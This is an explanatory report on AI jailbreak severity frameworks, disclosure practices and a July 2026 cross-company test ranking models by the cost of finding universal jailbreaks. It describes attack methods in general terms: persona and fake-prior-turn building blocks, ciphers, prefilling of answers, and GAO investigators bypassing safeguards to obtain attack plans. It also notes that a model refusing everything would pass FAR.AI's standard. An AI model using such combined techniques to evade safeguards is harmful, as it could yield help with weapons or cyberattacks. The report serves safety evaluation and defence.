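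Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been severe because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but a jailbreak's rating falls as other developers release more capable models, even though the attacks it helps with may do just as much damage. Competing developers can also use each other's models as the baseline. The framework can therefore show that a particular recall would achieve little without showing that the overall level of risk is acceptable.

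Four days before Anthropic's announcement, CNAS had also proposed four criteria. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in a long conversation or extended agentic task. Depth would matter for Fable 5 because an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can do much more than write one piece of code.

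The larger difference is over who decides. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to run a permanent process for jailbreak incidents. They would receive reports, reproduce the attack, try it on other developers' models, rate its severity, share information across the government and decide when the public could be told. The government would then choose a response based on the rating, ranging from a patch, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to a complete shutdown. CAISI and the NSA would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

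Under such a process, officials could have had the comparison with weaker models before they issued the order, rather than two weeks later. The comparison would not have settled the decision, though, because they could have accepted that the Amazon results were unremarkable and still worried about what someone might find next with the same technique.

### What has become of the framework

Anthropic's idea has since spread beyond the company. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a CVSS-style system for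 jailbreaks. The system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's criteria. As a proposal, it does not by itself oblige developers or governments to act on a rating.

Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but is not releasing it publicly. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it specifies when a jailbreak should lead to another withdrawal. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to give it early access to new models and their safeguards, which would cover part of what CNAS proposed.

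### Reporting jailbreaks

A severity scale is useful only if people who find jailbreaks can report them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reporting them. Both companies ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's grading by a rubric they could not see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

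After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports made through the channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it, but they suspect that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about weapons jailbreaks because of government pressure rather than a difference in risk.

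Some secrecy is justified because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it would help attackers. But Anthropic's weapons programme forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping prompts and harmful outputs confidential but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want agreements to let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.

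In December, a security researcher complained about a jailbreak that Anthropic had supposedly fixed, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an item on a Greek technology site that is bylined "newsbot" and links to IEEE Spectrum. He says that he reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude and that Anthropic marked them "resolved" but did not answer his reports. He says he tried one again a few days before the company's stock market debut, which Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, dates to 19 November, and the same prompts still worked.

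CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) supports part of this. It describes the same jailbreak, called Inception, and lists Claude among eight affected services. The centre, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, notified Anthropic on 6 March 2025. When it last revised the note at the end of April, it had received no statement from Anthropic or five other developers. The centre rates the jailbreak as low severity on its own. The Greek item relies on the researcher's word that the prompts still worked in November 2026, which the older note can't confirm.

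If he is right, "resolved" may have been accurate for an earlier model and stopped being true when Anthropic released a new one. Retesting old jailbreaks on each new model would catch this, and someone other than the developer could publish the results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and publish how long each fix took. In July, university researchers released FLARE-AI, an early version of the intake system, which sends reports into the CERT centre's existing process. It can pass a report on to a developer, but the developer still chooses whether to respond.

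## A cost comparison of four companies' safeguards in July 2026

Developers usually test their safeguards with their own questions and definition of success, so their published figures are hard to compare. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, published results from running the same attacks on the leading models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. It ranked the models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The version of Fable 5 it tested already had the classifier that Anthropic added after the June withdrawal.

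### Building the attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) divides known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the forbidden request, for example by placing it in an unfinished document for the model to complete. Another 21 support the request, for example by giving the model a persona or inventing earlier turns in which it complied. The other building blocks are 17 changes of format, such as ciphers, and six fixed follow-up messages.

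Our restaurant customer could put his question about the menu into a half-written newsletter, tell the assistant that it is a food critic, encode the text and then ask for more detail. The 67 blocks allow more than 100 million such combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the 23 ways of carrying the request. One experienced red-teamer built another 500 from blocks that tend to work in practice.

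The attacks had to obtain answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests were for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again dropping those that worked on fewer than half, and then used all 72 requests for the rest. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain, so an attack that worked only for explosives could qualify.

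### Grading the replies

A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave each reply three scores from 0 to 1: how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of the expected harmful detail it contained. A reply counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 on the first two and at least 0.5 on the third. FAR.AI's red-teamers then labelled 600 replies by hand to check the grader. The grader had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes.

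These misses make the 75% threshold stricter in practice. At the average error rates, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fail to qualify. In biology, the grader missed a third of real successes, so even an attack that worked every time would score about 67%. The error rate must vary between attacks, since ten qualified in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the grader's misses may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

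Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. They cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks damage the answers of more capable models less, but their test doesn't measure this.

### Results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
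| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert set was half the size of the random set, so the expert's advantage is larger in rates than in raw counts. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, about 12 times the rate for random attacks. On Gemini, 46% were, about 26 times the random rate. The expert did not tailor the attacks to either model. Both kinds of attack did well in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than found new ones.

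The researchers also tested three earlier models. They found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. In the third, Grok 4.3, they found ten biological ones using the expert's attacks. Grok 4.5 had none of those ten, but it had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other domains, so it was not safer overall.

### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 figures are the total spent on querying each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The figures depend on what each company charges. If SpaceXAI halved its prices, Grok would cost half as much to jailbreak without any change to its safeguards.

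A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which is roughly

cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × n × d.

Here c is the average price of a query, n is the number of attacks the attacker expects to try before confirming one, and d is a correction for near-duplicates. The attacker first tests each attack on eight requests, and s is the share of attacks that pass. The attacker then runs each attack that passed on 95 more requests, 103 in total, to confirm that it is reliable. If one attack in ten passes the first test, the attacker uses an average of 17.5 queries per attack instead of 103.

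By this measure, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini, leaving out biology. For an attacker who skips the quick test, the ranges rise to $719–$954 on Grok and about $1,900–$6,200 on Gemini. Grok is cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini in all these comparisons, but the order of the domains changes with the measure. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cyber was Grok's weakest domain, at $24 by the simple average. By the second measure, it was the most expensive of the four, perhaps because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates.

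Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and neither includes the cost of replacing banned accounts. The estimates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

The time an expert needs is another measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies reported that this time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours over six months for some models, though the institute eventually broke every system it tested. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation, so Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

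### How to read a result of zero

Finding nothing in 1,000 attempts doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. If a share p of all the combinations are universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 independent random picks all miss them is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the true rate could plausibly be that high. At that rate, 100 million combinations would include about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

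The zeros are still good evidence of a difference between companies. If Fable 5 had Gemini's rate of 1.8%, the chance of finding nothing in 1,000 attempts would be less than one in ten million. But the zeros don't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger. The figure of about $14,000 comes from the same statistical reasoning and is identical for both models, so it reflects the size of the test rather than their strength.

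The 0.3% limit also applies only to combinations of FAR.AI's 67 blocks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, such as GCG and the automated search that beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers in February, because running them on so many requests would cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, against which fixed attacks stop making progress. Their follow-up messages are fixed too, so the test provides little evidence about the kind of gradual steering that Conley and Chang tested.

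A search that finds no universal jailbreak can still have missed one. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June, although the UK institute had found one in April. OpenAI may have fixed that one before FAR.AI's search.

An attack that worked on half the requests in a domain would also count as a failure here, though it could still do harm. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) bypassed the safeguards of four AI platforms in spring 2026 and obtained plans for building a bomb or attacking the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) adds that the work took less than 12 hours on each platform. The GAO ran its tests before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out and tried only one scenario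 on each platform, so the results don't contradict FAR.AI's ranking.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI turned its test into a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards". A developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques reliably gets useful help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that a failing model lacks defences that competitors already use. The standard omits whole categories of attack, so FAR.AI does not treat a pass as proof of security.

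The standard also has no requirement about harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would pass and tie for first place on the leaderboard. This matters especially for Fable 5, because its safety margin is unusually large. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index includes a test of whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques.

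### Screening inputs, reasoning and outputs

Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses. Filters on the input and output should be able to decode common ciphers, read text in images and consider the earlier conversation. A separate monitor should check the model's reasoning before the user sees an answer. If our customer asks the model to call the dishes by the names of planets, for example, it may still use the dishes' real names while working out its reply. Hidden reasoning is harder for a user to disguise because developers don't have to train it to follow the user's instructions about style.

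They also recommend probes that monitor the model's internal activity, like those in Anthropic's later classifiers, and training the model not to let users override the developer's instructions. Finally, developers should test combinations of attacks, since techniques that fail separately may work together.

The researchers did not switch any of these layers on or off to measure its effect. But when they sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, they recorded how often each company's system blocked them before the model produced any text. The table averages the results for the two kinds of request.

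| Subject of request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 100% | 88% |

Google and SpaceXAI blocked most biological requests at this stage but few or none in most other domains. Random search found universal jailbreaks for both companies' models in every domain except biology. This suggests that early blocking helps, and that both companies could extend a defence they already run. But early blocking can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.6 Sol also let most chemical and explosives requests through to the model and still resisted every attack. A later stage, such as the model's own refusals or a filter on its output, must have stopped the attacks there.

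Timm and colleagues also credit time and investment. Anthropic first deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent two months later, so both companies had about a year to improve their safeguards.

### Responses from the companies

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. That criticism is fair, since the test didn't check whether answers were accurate, but it doesn't explain why two competitors' models resisted the same attacks. An Anthropic spokesperson attributed the company's result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

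FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, has some ties to the industry it ranks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclose that it tests models for developers before release. It also sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. An outside ranking by F5, a company that sells security products, gives some support to FAR.AI's results. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) used a different test in August and also put Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last.

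### Newer models

FAR.AI promised to add new models to the leaderboard as companies release them. In November it published a separate test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, titled *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, but with up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time. Qi and colleagues used this prefilling attack on Llama-2 in 2024, so at least one leading developer had still not fixed a well-known weakness.

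SpaceXAI's safeguards may have improved. In F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, its newer Grok 4.7 High ranks third with a score of 93.31, behind Claude Sonnet 5 at 98.00 and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 94.61. F5's test differs from FAR.AI's, so the ranking doesn't show how many of the July jailbreaks would still work.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. Gray Swan draws attacks, including adaptive ones, from the public red-teaming contests it runs.

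| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models again did better than Google's, but some attacks on them succeeded. Gray Swan counts individual successes, while FAR.AI counts only techniques that work on most of a domain, so the non-zero rates don't show that these models are weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of at least one chemical success against GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 12 against Gemini 4 Neon.
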